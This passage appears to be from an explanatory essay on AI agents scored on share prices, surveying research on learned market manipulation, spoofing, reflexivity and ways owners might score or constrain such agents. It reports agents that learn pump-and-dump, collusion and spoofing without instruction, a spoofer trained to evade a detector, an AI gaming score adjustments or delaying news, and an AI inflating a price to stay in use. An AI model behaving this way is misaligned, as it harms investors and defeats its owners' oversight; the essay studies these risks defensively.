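Mizuta then ran the same search with prices fixed in advance, as in backtesting, the usual way to test a trading program on historical data. The agent couldn't move the price, and it found an ordinary strategy of buying while the shares were below their fundamental value.

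This comparison suggests that how developers train a trading program can matter as much as its goal. A program trained only on historical prices cannot learn that its own trades move them. It might learn this by trading in a live market or a realistic simulation. A language model could learn it without trading, because its training data includes many descriptions of pump-and-dump schemes.

There are good reasons to treat the result as a proof of possibility. Mizuta ran the whole search only once. The 900 traders used the same random numbers every time, so the agent could tailor its list to one market, and the list could not be tested on another. The traders also followed trends very strongly, with weights of up to 100 on past price movements, compared with a maximum of 1 on fundamental value.

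In recent work by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, several agents manipulate a price together, and the victims are also trend-followers. Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the agents use Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every action in every situation and updates it after each result. In the manipulation experiments, the agents can also plan by taking into account how an action now will affect their later opportunities.

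When the asset's fundamental value rises, these agents buy together and push the price well above that value. Investors who buy because the price is rising then buy too. The agents then sell, and the price returns to the fundamental value. The agents never communicate with each other. Simpler Q-learning agents, which only react to past results, don't produce this pattern.

The coordination is surprising because each agent has good reasons not to cooperate. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the bubble is large, every agent would like to sell before the others do. And if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing an agent that didn't cooperate. The agents overcome these obstacles by learning rules that make their behaviour depend on whether the price has crossed certain thresholds. The destabilising strategies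 appear when trend-following is strong, which fits Mizuta's result.

In a companion experiment with the simpler agents, the three researchers found that AI speculators also learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which raised their joint profits and made prices less informative. This happened only when the market had very little noise or a lot of it. The agents learned to punish one another for aggressive trading when there was little noise, and when there was a lot, they gave up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky results, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". A market full of such agents would give owners a worse measure of their company even if nobody was trying to move its price.

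Goldstein argues that laboratory results for AI agents should carry over to the real world because the agents can't tell the two apart. That is plausible when the agents see only a table of numbers, but it doesn't address whether the simulated market resembles a real one, for example in how many traders follow trends and how limited others are in betting against a bubble. Goldstein's account also gives no figures for the size of the manipulation.

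### Overpricing without a plan to sell

In those experiments the agents had to sell to profit. Foscari and colleagues instead examine agents paid on the current market value of what they hold, which is how most funds measure performance. Their model has two players. The taker decides how much to buy or sell, and the maker, who stands ready to trade, decides how far each trade moves the price. Both own cash and shares, and neither can sell shares it doesn't have.

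Trades between the two only move cash and shares back and forth. A rise in the price makes both richer on paper. If the maker holds 60 shares and the taker 40, an extra dollar on the price adds $60 to one portfolio and $40 to the other. In the model, a player's expected gain in each round is

(expected change in price) × (shares held)

so both want the same thing, although neither has agreed to anything.

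Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of learning methods will learn strategies that keep pushing the price above its fundamental path. In their simulations, the market maker learned to let purchases move the price a lot and sales hardly at all, and trading volume shrank. Both players' reported wealth then grew, but they could not have turned it into cash because there was nobody else to sell to.

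The paper is mostly mathematics, with a few small simulations. It includes no outside investors who might notice that the price no longer reflects fundamentals, and Foscari and colleagues say they are not predicting that real prices will rise without limit. They present the result as a proof of concept for an incentive that other forces might outweigh. For owners, the result suggests that two honest AIs rewarded on market value could inflate the price of a thinly traded asset without either following a recognisable scheme.

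Their model also makes the testable prediction that the shared incentive to inflate the price disappears in a market where each bet on a rise matches a bet on a fall. The incentive exists because somebody owns every share, so a higher price makes shareholders richer as a group. When the bets match, total holdings are zero, so a higher price doesn't make traders richer overall.

### Prediction markets

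Prediction markets are of this kind. They trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. Instead of using the share price, the pump maker's owners could score their AI on the price of a contract that pays out if sales exceed $400 million two years from now. But the AI would then have an outside stake in the contract's price, and Foscari and colleagues' prediction applies only to traders without such a stake.

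Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make such a market more accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a price of 40 cents and the AI pushes it up to 60. Anyone can now bet against the sales target for 40 cents and get back 60 cents on average. This expected profit, which comes at the manipulator's expense, gives other traders a reason to study the company and correct the price.

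In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders know that a manipulator is present but are unsure what price it wants. They subtract the effect they expect it to have on the price. The part they can't predict acts like the noise in Grossman and Stiglitz's model and leads traders to gather more information. The price becomes more accurate on average if this research adds more accuracy than the unpredicted part removes.

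This works only if traders have enough money and interest to respond, and if the error is worth correcting. If the AI pushes the price only from 40 to 45 cents, a bet against it costs 55 cents and returns 60 on average. The gain is 9% over two years, which is hardly better than a savings account and much riskier.

To test how well real traders correct a manipulated price, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed bets that shifted the price in a random direction in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. They then recorded prices every hour. Other traders undid part of the change, but the effect was still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

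Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders learn from the price as well as correcting it. A trader who thought an event had a 40% chance and sees a price of 60 cents may conclude that others know something she doesn't, and raise her estimate. The manipulated price then becomes part of the evidence traders use to judge whether it is right. Their model also predicts that the correction slows as the price approaches its starting point, which would leave small errors in place for a long time.

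The two findings are compatible. Hanson and Oprea describe a market whose traders expect manipulation and can profit from research, while many of the markets in the experiment were small and their traders had no warning. Play money also gives people less reason to correct an error, so the effects might fade faster in markets that use real money. But a contract about one pump maker's sales would probably attract few traders, and the AI would know far more about the company than any of them. Such a market seems closer to those in the experiment than to the one in the theory.

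### Mango Markets

A small market is especially risky when a computer program pays out automatically based on that market's price. Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange that ran as a program on a blockchain. It let customers borrow against their holdings, which it valued at current market prices. Few people traded the exchange's own token, MNGO.

In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts there and used them to sell himself contracts on more than 400 million MNGO. One account would gain if the token rose, and the other would lose the same amount. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges from which the program took its prices. Within half an hour the token's price rose more than tenfold from about 4 cents. Each 10-cent rise added over $40 million to the first account's paper profits. Eisenberg borrowed against those profits and withdrew about $110 million in other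 cryptocurrencies, most of what the exchange held for its customers. The price of MNGO then collapsed, and the contracts backing the loans were worth almost nothing.

Eisenberg's purchases of MNGO didn't need to make money themselves, because they raised a price that the lending program relied on, and he profited from the loans. This is an example of the outside-stake problem in a deployed market, with a human manipulator and real losses. Eisenberg publicly described his actions as a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said he believed they were legal. He later returned about $67 million under a deal that MNGO holders approved.

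In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge overturned all three verdicts. He vacated the two commodities convictions because the case had too little connection to New York, as Eisenberg had made the trades from Puerto Rico. That part of the ruling did not decide whether the trades were legal, and it did not rule out a new trial elsewhere.

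The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to Mango Markets. The program checked the value of the account and released the money, without requiring borrowers to promise that they would repay or that the prices of their holdings were genuine.

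## When the price changes the company

The examples so far have mostly treated the pump maker's value (V) as independent of its share price (P). In them, an AI that pushed the price of a $20 share to $30 created a $10 error and changed nothing else. But a company can use a high share price to raise money, buy rivals and hire people, which may make it more valuable. A low price can damage the company by making these things harder. The price then affects V, and therefore the size of the error.

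### Reflexivity

The investor George Soros calls this kind of two-way influence reflexivity. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) starts from the claims that people never have an entirely accurate view of a situation they are taking part in, and that their views change the situation through what they do. Beliefs don't affect whether it is raining, but a listener's response to "I love you" may change the speaker's feelings, and so whether the statement is true.

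Ordinary mispricing involves only the first claim. If investors pay $30 for a share worth $20 and the company carries on as before, they have misjudged its value without changing it. Reflexivity also requires the price to affect the company's future earnings. Soros complains that behavioural economists study how people misprice assets but neglect how the mispricing affects the fundamentals.

Soros's simplest example is a property boom. Lenders assume that the value of a house doesn't depend on how much they lend. When they lend more freely, buyers bid up house prices and fewer borrowers default, so lending looks safer and lenders relax their standards further. When the process reverses, forced sales push prices down. Soros thinks most feedback in markets corrects errors and only occasionally reinforces them until beliefs are too far from reality to last.

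Economists have mostly been unimpressed by Soros's theory of reflexivity. Robert Solow doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations, according to The New York Review of Books. He had a fair point, because if price depends on value and value depends on price, the two equations can be solved together. If V = 16 + 0.2P, and the market is accurate so that P = V, then both are $20. Christopher Neely of the St. Louis Fed, reviewing Soros's 1998 book, complained that it invented new terms for common or ill-defined concepts, and listed economists who had already studied trend-following and markets with several possible equilibria. In *Reflexivity and equilibria*, Guala (2013) argues that standard theory can describe feedback loops. The real difficulty, in his view, is that market participants and theorists sometimes lack the information to identify the equilibria and tipping points. *Reflexivity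 unpacked* breaks the idea into parts that other researchers have analysed well, such as self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty.

The critics are right that reflexivity needs no new kind of economics, and Soros calls his approach very rudimentary. It can't predict when a boom will end. But his central claim, that prices can change fundamentals, is more specific than saying that investors are often wrong, and economists have since worked out much of it in detail.

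### How a share price affects the business

A high share price makes new capital cheap. To raise $300 million, the pump maker has to sell 15 million new shares at $20 but only 10 million at $30. At the higher price, it can also pay its staff with fewer shares. An engineer who accepts $30,000 of her pay in shares gets 1,500 at $20 and 1,000 at $30. If the price later collapses, the company may lose the engineers who were staying for their shares.

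The price also affects people who never trade the shares. In *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) note that share prices influence credit-rating agencies, whose decisions affect how easily a company can borrow. Employees and customers may use the price too. A farmer might hesitate to buy a pump with a ten-year guarantee from a company whose shares have just lost half their value.

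Companies can also pay for acquisitions with their own shares. In the conglomerate boom of the late 1960s, companies such as Textron, LTV and Teledyne used inflated shares to buy one business after another. Suppose a conglomerate has 100 million shares, earns $1 a share and trades at $30. It issues 16.7 million new shares to buy a company that earns $50 million and that investors value at ten times earnings, or $500 million. Earnings per share rise to $1.29, although neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for growth and still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to almost $39, and the conglomerate can make its next purchase with fewer shares. To keep growing this way, the conglomerates had to buy bigger and bigger companies. One of them, Reliance, tried to buy Chemical Bank and failed, and investors began to question the reported growth.

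Finally, managers can learn from the price. A manager may know more about her company than any single investor does, but investors as a group may know more about its competitors, its customers or a business it wants to buy. Bond and colleagues examine this channel most closely.

### Evidence that managers respond to prices

Showing that managers respond to share prices is difficult, because good news can raise both the price and investment without one causing the other. Researchers therefore test whether the link is stronger where managers have more to learn from the price. Bond and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Yuanzhi Luo that found companies were much more likely to cancel an acquisition after a bad market reaction when the deal was reversible and investors plausibly knew something the managers didn't. A 1991 study had found no such effect. Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang found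 in 2007 that investment followed the share price more closely when the price contained more private information from traders.

More recent work supports this. *Should I Stay or Should I Grow?* finds that managers who publish a forecast of their capital spending then adjust it according to the market's reaction, but only when the forecast encourages informed trading. Companies that made these adjustments tended to perform better later. In 2019 Goldstein, Liu and Yang surveyed all 3,628 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen about whether and why they watched share prices (*The Real Effects of the Chinese Stock Market*). *Market Feedback* (Yang, 2022) reports that companies with less informed managers were more likely to watch prices in order to learn from them, and companies short of capital were more likely to watch them in order to raise finance. The companies' investment decisions were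 highly consistent with their answers.

It is less clear how much the price matters. In 1990 Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that share returns added little to predictions of a company's investment once they knew its sales and cash flow, and concluded that the stock market was something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues object that a pilot who can see out of the window also learns little from the instruments on most flights, but the instruments may occasionally prevent a crash. They add that in the same data, share returns one standard deviation above average over three years went with 31% higher investment growth, compared with average growth of 48%.

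All these studies concern human managers, and managers who follow prices will also follow errors in them. Goldstein's lecture slides, *Information in Financial Markets and Its Real Effects* (2022), describe companies that cut their own investment after a shock to their peers' share prices, and suggest that noise in prices might also have real effects.

### Cheap capital from an inflated price

Suppose the pump maker is worth $20 a share, but its AI spreads a false rumour of large orders and the price reaches $30. The company sells 10 million new shares for $300 million and spends the money on a factory. It now has 110 million shares, and the value of each depends on the factory.

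| Value of the factory | Value of each share | Gain or loss to old shareholders | Gain or loss to new shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $18.18 | −$182 million | −$118 million |
| $300 million | $20.91 | +$91 million | −$91 million |
| $900 million | $26.36 | +$636 million | −$36 million |
| $1.3 billion | $30.00 | +$1 billion | $0 |

If the factory is a complete waste, everyone loses. If it is worth $900 million, the company's value rises most of the way to the inflated price. The buyers paid $30 because of orders that didn't exist, but in hindsight $30 might look like a slightly high forecast. The engineer who accepted 1,000 shares as $30,000 of pay then has shares worth $26,364.

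Whether the inflated price did any good depends on what would have happened without it. If the company could have sold 15 million shares at $20, it would have built the same factory, and the new shareholders would have gained $78 million instead of losing $36 million. In that case the rumour added nothing to the company's value and only moved about $115 million from new shareholders to old ones. If nobody would have provided the money at $20, the rumour made a valuable factory possible, but the new shareholders who paid for it still lost money, and the old shareholders received all the gain.

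So a high value later doesn't prove that the earlier price was honest. To judge that, we would need to know what the AI and the investors knew on the day of the sale. Even in the bottom row, the AI lied and was lucky that nobody lost.

In the second row, the factory is worth exactly what it cost, so building it adds nothing. The old shareholders would gain the same $91 million if the company left the money in the bank. An AI that serves only the present owners therefore has a reason to sell overpriced shares even when the company has no use for the cash.

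### Profiting from a cancelled factory

An outsider can also exploit a company's attention to its share price. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) shows how a trader with no private information about a company can profit by making it abandon a good investment.

Here is their model with illustrative numbers. The pump maker is worth $20 a share without a new factory. The factory will add $10 a share if demand is high and subtract $6 if it is low, and the two are equally likely. The average gain is $2, so the manager will build unless she gets bad news. There is a 90% chance that a speculator knows whether demand will be high or low.

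Trading takes place in two rounds before the manager decides. In each round, the speculator can buy one share, sell one or do nothing. Another trader does one of the same three things at random. A market maker sees only the two orders combined and sets the price at the shares' expected value. The manager sees the combined orders too.

Now suppose the speculator knows nothing about demand. She borrows a share and sells it anyway.

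1. Two times in three, the other trader doesn't buy, so the market maker sees net selling. The speculator clearly doesn't have good news and probably has bad news. The price drops to $20, the manager cancels the factory, and the speculator breaks even.
2. One time in three, the other trader buys and the orders cancel out. The speculator sells her borrowed share for $23.67. The price is above $22 because the market maker expects the next round to reveal more about demand, which would let the manager cancel a bad factory. The speculator knows that she has nothing to reveal.
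3. She then sells a second borrowed share. In two thirds of these cases the selling shows, the price falls to $20 and the manager cancels. The speculator buys back both shares at $20 and makes $3.67.
4. In the remaining third, the orders cancel out again. She sells the second share for $22 and the company builds the factory. The shares are worth $22 on average, so she makes $1.67 on average.

She makes $1 on average. About 56 cents comes from selling at a price that includes the value of information she doesn't have, and about 44 cents from causing the company to drop a factory that was worth building. Her first sale reduces the factory's expected contribution from 67 to 22 cents a share.

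The manager has good reason to take selling seriously, because a speculator who sells usually does know something. In this model, watching the market helps the company on average. If it didn't, the manager would ignore the market and the manipulation would stop working. Goldstein and Guembel suggest that a company could protect itself by committing to go ahead with a project after moderate selling and cancel it only after heavy selling.

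The trick doesn't work in reverse, because a speculator who buys shares loses money when the company makes a mistake, whereas a short seller, who sells borrowed shares, profits. If a factory would lose $2 a share on average, the company would normally reject it. The speculator might persuade the manager to build it by buying shares, but she would then own part of a company that had just wasted $2 a share. She would also have overpaid, because the price she paid included the value of information that didn't exist.

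This reassuring result about buying depends on two assumptions. The first is that the price matters only because the manager learns from it. If a higher price also brings in cheap capital, buying may make the company more valuable. Goldstein and Guembel describe a 2004 model by Khanna and Sonti in which purchases raise a company's value when business conditions are good, and a trader who already owns shares may buy more despite having bad news. The second assumption is that the trader cares what the shares turn out to be worth. An AI whose owners record its score before the factory opens can gain from buying even if the factory then loses money.

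### Why bad news can stay out of the price

A trader who has genuine bad news about a company may have a reason not to sell its shares. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2011), in *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage*, illustrate this with Coca-Cola's plan to buy Quaker Oats. Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% on 20 November 2000, when news of the talks came out. They fell another 2% the next day, and later that day the board rejected the deal. The day after, the shares rose 8%. A trader who had shorted the shares because the deal was a bad idea may well have lost money, despite being right about the deal.

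Suppose the pump maker announces a purchase that would cut its value from $20 to $17 a share. A speculator who knows this can sell borrowed shares at $19. If the purchase goes ahead, she makes $2 a share, but if her selling alerts the board and it cancels, the shares return to $20 and she loses $1. She should not sell if the chance of cancellation is above two thirds. A speculator with good news doesn't have this problem, because her buying encourages the company to go ahead with a good plan and makes her shares more valuable.

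Traders therefore act on good news more readily than on bad. Investors can't simply treat a lack of trading as a bad sign, because they can't tell whether a trader is holding back bad news or nobody has any news. As a result, bad news enters the price more slowly than good news, and companies go ahead with some investments that at least one trader knows are bad.

A 2000 study by Harrison Hong, Terence Lim and Jeremy Stein found that bad news enters share prices more slowly than good news. They suspected that managers publicise good news more eagerly, which could explain the finding as well as the theory from Edmans and colleagues does. If that theory is right, a company that quickly corrects its mistakes will see fewer warnings in its share price.

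### When the price already anticipates the decision

The pump maker's owners might decide to replace their AI whenever a fall in the share price shows that the AI is doing badly. But if traders expect the replacement to fix the problem, the price may not fall.

Suppose the company is worth $18 a share if the AI is running it well and $12 if it isn't. Traders know which is true, but the owners don't. Replacing a bad AI would add $6 a share, and replacing a good one would waste money. If the AI is bad, neither price can be right. At $12, the owners will replace the AI, which makes the shares worth $18. At $18, they will assume the AI is running the company well and keep it, which leaves the shares worth $12.

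Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 2010. As Bond and colleagues explain in their survey, it arises when a corrective action makes a troubled company worth as much as a healthy one, so that a single price can correspond to either. The decision-maker then needs some information independent of the price. If the pump maker's owners had an inspector who could tell a good AI from a bad one, they could act on the inspector's report, and the price would be $18 in both cases without misleading anyone. The results of a 2011 laboratory experiment were broadly consistent with the theory.

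Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford noticed a similar problem for central banks in 1997. If a central bank responded perfectly to private forecasts of inflation, forecasters would expect it to hit its 2% target every time. Their forecasts would stay at 2% whatever was happening in the economy, so the bank would have nothing to respond to.

Even an accurate share price may not help a company decide what to do. In a 1997 model by James Dow and Gary Gorton, traders may not research whether a new factory would be worth building because they expect the company not to build it, and the company doesn't build it because nobody has done the research. The share price correctly reflects a company with no new factory. Bond and colleagues therefore distinguish how well a price forecasts a company's value from how well it reveals what decision-makers need to know. Owners who want a score may care mostly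 about the forecast, but an AI deciding whether to build needs to know if the factory is worthwhile.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Machine-learning researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a model that predicts traffic jams may lead drivers to take other roads. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a formal account of performative prediction in 2020. A share price is performative in this sense whenever it affects the company.

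Suppose a widely trusted forecasting model values the pump maker at $30 and investors pay that price. Under the earlier equation, V = 16 + 0.2P, the company turns out to be worth $22. The forecast was $8 too high, and the model's makers can see the error. If the company depended much more on its share price, so that V = 2 + 0.9P, the only price that matches the value would still be $20, but a forecast of $30 would produce a company worth $29. The model would seem to have been wrong by only $1. If its makers retrained it on the result, it would forecast $29, then $28.10, and take many rounds to get close to $20. Strong feedback therefore makes a bad forecast look accurate, and testing forecasts against outcomes becomes a poor way to catch manipulation.

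Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, add that AI trading systems can train on the effects of their own earlier predictions. If a system predicts that the pump maker's shares will rise and many funds buy on its advice, the shares can rise even if the company hasn't changed, and the next version of the system learns from what looks like a success. Meng and Chen estimate the strength of this feedback from how long prices differ from fundamentals, and acknowledge that this isn't direct evidence of cause and effect.

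### AI valuations that depend on confidence

In the examples above, only one price matched the company's value. If several prices can match it, the same company can be worth a great deal when investors are confident and much less when they aren't, and investors are not mistaken in either case. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that the high valuations of companies involved in AI could depend on confidence in this way.

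Normally, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because the number of workers who can use it is limited. Caballero assumes that AI can do workers' tasks, so building more AI also adds labour, and for a while the return on new capital stops falling. More income goes to people who own capital, and they save a larger proportion of it as they get richer. As savings grow, investors accept lower returns, which supports high asset prices.

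An economy like this can settle with either a little capital or a lot. Moving from the first state to the second requires a period of high valuations, because companies build faster when the market values capital at more than it costs to replace. If investors become optimistic, valuations jump, companies build, and the resulting wealth can eventually justify the optimism. If investors lose confidence halfway, valuations fall, investment collapses, and the economy returns to where it started. This can happen without any change in technology, because the pessimism is self-fulfilling.

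Caballero calls this a possibility argument and doesn't claim that today's valuations fit the model. The mechanism also requires the cost of expanding quickly to be neither very low nor very high. But the model shows why there may be no simple answer to whether AI shares are a bubble, since high prices could be justified for as long as people believe in them and still be fragile.

The owners of an AI company on such a path can't calculate the error in its share price from its technology and accounts alone, because the error also depends on whether other investors stay confident. A single company is unlikely to determine whether they do. An AI that ran such a company and was scored on its share price would be rewarded or punished largely for what everyone else came to believe.

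## Ways to use market signals that are harder to manipulate

An AI scored on a share price can gain from any error in that price. Owners who still want to use the information in the price can change how they score the AI, give it less control over the price, or train it not to manipulate. The law also limits what the AI may do. Each of these safeguards stops some tactics but not others.

### Scoring the AI later

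A false rumour of large orders raises the pump maker's price only until the truth comes out, so the simplest remedy is to wait before measuring the price. Companies already do this with executives. *The Optimal Timing of CEO Compensation* (Chaigneau, 2012) notes that executives' shares typically vest after three years.

Waiting also adds noise, because recessions and other events unrelated to the manager's work affect the price. In Chaigneau's model, the price becomes a better measure as investors learn about the company, but a worse one as chance events accumulate. If investors learn quickly at first and slowly later, the best single date is when learning improves the measure at the same rate as chance events worsen it.

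Suppose investors' ignorance about the pump maker initially adds a variance of 16 to its share price and this amount halves every year, while chance events add 2 a year. The total variance is 16 at the start, 8 after two years, 8 after three and 10.5 after five. It is lowest after about two and a half years, so that is the best date. If the variance from ignorance halves only every three years, the best date hardly changes, but more than half of that variance still remains in the price then.

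Owners of an AI should probably wait longer than this. Noise matters in the model because human managers dislike risk and want extra pay for bearing it, but an AI may not. The calculation also treats the remaining ignorance as luck, but an AI can exploit that ignorance.

Delaying a reward fails if the agent can get around the delay. *Liquidity and Manipulation of Executive Compensation Schemes* (Axelson and Baliga, 2008) reports that Enron's top executives withdrew $32 million from their deferred-pay accounts in the year before the company went bankrupt, despite a 10% penalty. An AI might persuade its owners to score it early by showing them impressive interim results.

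### Averaging over many dates

If the owners score the AI on the average of 250 daily prices instead of a single closing price, a one-day jump of $1 adds only 0.4 cents to the score. Averaging also spreads the manager's risk, and Chaigneau shows that without manipulation the best contract would use the whole history of the price.

However, averaging gives the AI a reason to manipulate the price every day. Suppose a trick raises the price by $1 for one day and costs the owners 1 cent a share, which nobody notices until after the scoring. An AI scored on one date would use the trick once, while an AI scored on the average would use it 250 times, raising its score by the same $1 but costing the owners $2.50 a share. Chaigneau concludes that using only a few dates may be better, and suggests this as a reason companies do so.

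The effect of averaging depends on how the AI manipulates the signal. In the e-and-m model, if the damage stays hidden until after the scoring, an AI scored on the average of ten dates does the same total amount of manipulation, spread across those dates. The owners lose as much as they would with one date, but the score is inflated by only a tenth as much, which helps them compare AIs. Picking one date at random and keeping it secret doesn't reduce the losses either, because an AI that maximises its expected score will treat 250 equally likely dates exactly like an average of them.

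### Why a contract might leave room for manipulation

Axelson and Baliga argue that making manipulation impossible can backfire, because the owners and the manager may rewrite a long-term contract once the work is done.

Suppose the pump maker promises a human manager $10 million in two years if a new pump succeeds. The pump has a 50% chance of success if she works on it and none if she doesn't. She values each delayed dollar at 80 cents. A sales forecast comes out after a year and is right 80% of the time.

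If everyone can see the forecast and it is good, the promise will cost the company $8 million on average but is worth only $6.4 million to her, so both sides are content if the company pays her $6.4 million now. After a bad forecast, they settle for $1.6 million. Each deal is sensible when they make it, but her pay now depends on the forecast instead of the pump. If she does no work, she still gets a good forecast one time in five and collects $2.56 million on average. If she works, she collects $4 million on average, so working gains her only $1.44 million.

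Now suppose she can manipulate the forecast so thoroughly that the company learns nothing from it, though she still knows the truth. The company won't offer her $6.4 million, because she would accept whether she expected success or failure, and the promise it replaced would cost only $5 million on average. It offers $1.6 million instead, which she accepts only if she expects failure. In this case, working gains her $2.4 million. Axelson and Baliga think this helps explain why companies let executives cash in options early, even though some use the chance to sell overpriced shares.

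The result holds only if the manager is fairly patient and the early signal isn't very informative. In this example, if she valued a delayed dollar at less than about 57 cents, the company would buy her out whatever she expected.

The argument is much weaker for an AI, which has no expenses and no reason to want its reward early. Its owners may be impatient, for example because they want scores for training the next version, but they can commit to waiting instead of tolerating any manipulation.

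### Adjusting the score

Ralston Purina's managers collected their award partly because the whole market rose. Subtracting the return on similar companies' shares from the company's own return removes most of that luck. If the pump maker's shares rise by 12% and shares in its industry rise by 9%, the AI scores 3%.

The AI can exploit this adjustment by borrowing until the shares move one and a half times as much as the industry. It then scores 5% in a year when the industry gains 10%, without managing the company any better. It can also score well by damaging its rivals, which hurts owners who also hold shares in those rivals. The subtraction also does not remove errors that affect only the pump maker, which are the kind its AI can most easily create.

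Axelson and Baliga have another objection to subtracting the industry's return. A manager who learns early how the industry will do has private information about what her long-term pay is worth, which helps stop the company from buying her out of it. Subtraction removes that protection, so "pay for luck" can be part of a good contract. This objection also matters less for an AI.

A clawback takes back a reward that later proves undeserved. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, requires officers to repay bonuses and gains on share sales from a year whose accounts are later found to have broken the rules. This works only if somebody finds the violation and can prove it. It wouldn't apply to an AI that held back good news until December or timed buybacks to raise its score. Owners can correct an AI's score years later, but that doesn't undo anything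 the system has already learned from training on the old score.

Capping the score removes the reward for pushing the price to extremes, but it can also create a reason to delay gains. Many bonus plans have caps, and managers who have reached one tend to delay sales until the following year, which makes the next bonus easier to earn. An AI that reached an annual cap in October would likewise have a reason to hold back good news until January.

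Owners can also include measures that are hard to fake, such as cash received from customers or failure rates from an independent laboratory. Summing the measures gives weak protection, because the false rumour that raised the pump maker's price by $1 and lowered its value by 5 cents would still score 95 cents. If the owners used the lower of the two changes instead, the rumour would score minus 5 cents. The AI could still inflate the cash figure by offering discounts to customers who pay early, so each new measure needs its own auditor.

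### Giving the AI less control over the price

Owners can forbid the AI to trade the company's shares and let the board decide on buybacks. This prevents the most direct tactic, buying shares to raise the price, but the AI may still control the information that leads others to trade.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans* describes an executive who tells an AI agent to keep her employer's shares below 25% of her investments. The agent monitors a portfolio of £1 million, including £250,000 of those shares. If she moves £200,000 of cash to another account, the shares become 31% of the monitored portfolio, and the agent sells some. If she moved the cash because she knew that bad results were coming, she may have used inside information without ordering a sale. Similarly, if the pump maker's board had a rule to buy back shares whenever the company's cash passed $100 million, its AI could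 trigger a buyback just by delaying December payments to suppliers.

A separate office could decide what to disclose and when. It would need its own access to sales records and test results. This would stop the AI from hiding a failed field test, though the AI would still choose which tests to run. If the office were another AI scored on the share price, the separation would achieve very little. The owners could instead score that AI on the accuracy of its forecasts, but this raises a problem discussed below in the section on competing forecasters.

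The owners could also stop using the share price as a reward and treat it as evidence. If the shares fell when the AI proposed buying a rival, the owners could investigate before deciding, or hold the kind of shareholder vote that Hart and Zingales favour. The AI would then have less reason to distort the price, which would make the price better evidence. But if the owners also used the price to decide whether to keep the AI, and staying in use served the AI's goals, the AI would again gain from a higher price.

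Human judgement can fail too, as Brunnermeier explains in discussing rules that require people to approve an AI's larger trades. If a rule covers too few trades, the AI acts unchecked when it matters most, and if it covers too many, people stop reading what they approve. People also approve blindly when they can't understand an action, so the rule makes them liable for something they don't control. The pump maker's shareholders would be in much the same position if the AI wrote the documents for their vote.

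### Training a trader not to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tried to train a trading agent to avoid manipulation. This is difficult because spoofing consists of ordinary actions in a particular sequence. Placing and cancelling orders are both legal, so a programmer can't simply forbid either.

Byrd first wrote a program that spoofed on purpose in a simulated market of about a thousand traders. A neural network then learned to recognise the program's behaviour from 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, with spoofing in about 3% of the sequences. On sequences it hadn't seen, the network missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

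Next came agents that learned by trial and error to make money. One couldn't cancel orders, so it couldn't spoof. Another could, and without any instruction to manipulate it learned to spoof. Byrd then used the network to guide similar agents in two ways. In the first, the reward for a profitable trade became

r × (1 − Θ)

where r is the original reward and Θ is the network's reading, from 0 for honest trading to 1 for certain spoofing. In the second, the agent checked each possible action against its recent history and became less likely to choose those that would look like spoofing.

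| Agent | Average reading (Θ) | Agent's average daily profit | Average daily loss of each order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Guided through its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Guided through its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Byrd concludes that guided agents can make good profits without learning to spoof, but the last column gives some reason to doubt this. Spoofing fools order-book traders because they predict prices from the orders that others have placed. Each of these traders lost about 47 times as much with a guided agent in the market as with the restricted agent, which couldn't cancel orders. The guided agents may have earned their extra profit from legitimate waiting orders, which the restricted agent couldn't place, or from a form of manipulation that the network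 didn't detect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts only a high reading from the network as spoofing, and Byrd acknowledges that guidance can stop only the behaviour it detects.

Training against a detector also rewards an agent for avoiding detection. Byrd cites a 2020 study in which Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofing program to disguise its orders as ordinary market-making, while training a detector to tell the two apart. Byrd recommends using several detectors together. They would still miss tactics nobody had anticipated, and a spoofing detector would not have caught the misleading posts in Byrd's later experiment.

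### Forecasters that compete

The owners could ask a separate AI to forecast the results of each plan and then choose a plan themselves, instead of letting one AI run the company. Even an AI rewarded only for accuracy has a reason to mislead them, because its forecasts affect which plan they choose.

Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B a 25% chance. The owners score the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This standard rule rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect events. If the forecaster is honest, the owners choose A, and its expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance, they choose B, and its expected score is −0.56. It gains by lying because B's result is easier to predict. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can fully solve this problem if the rule doesn't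 depend on which outcomes the owners prefer.

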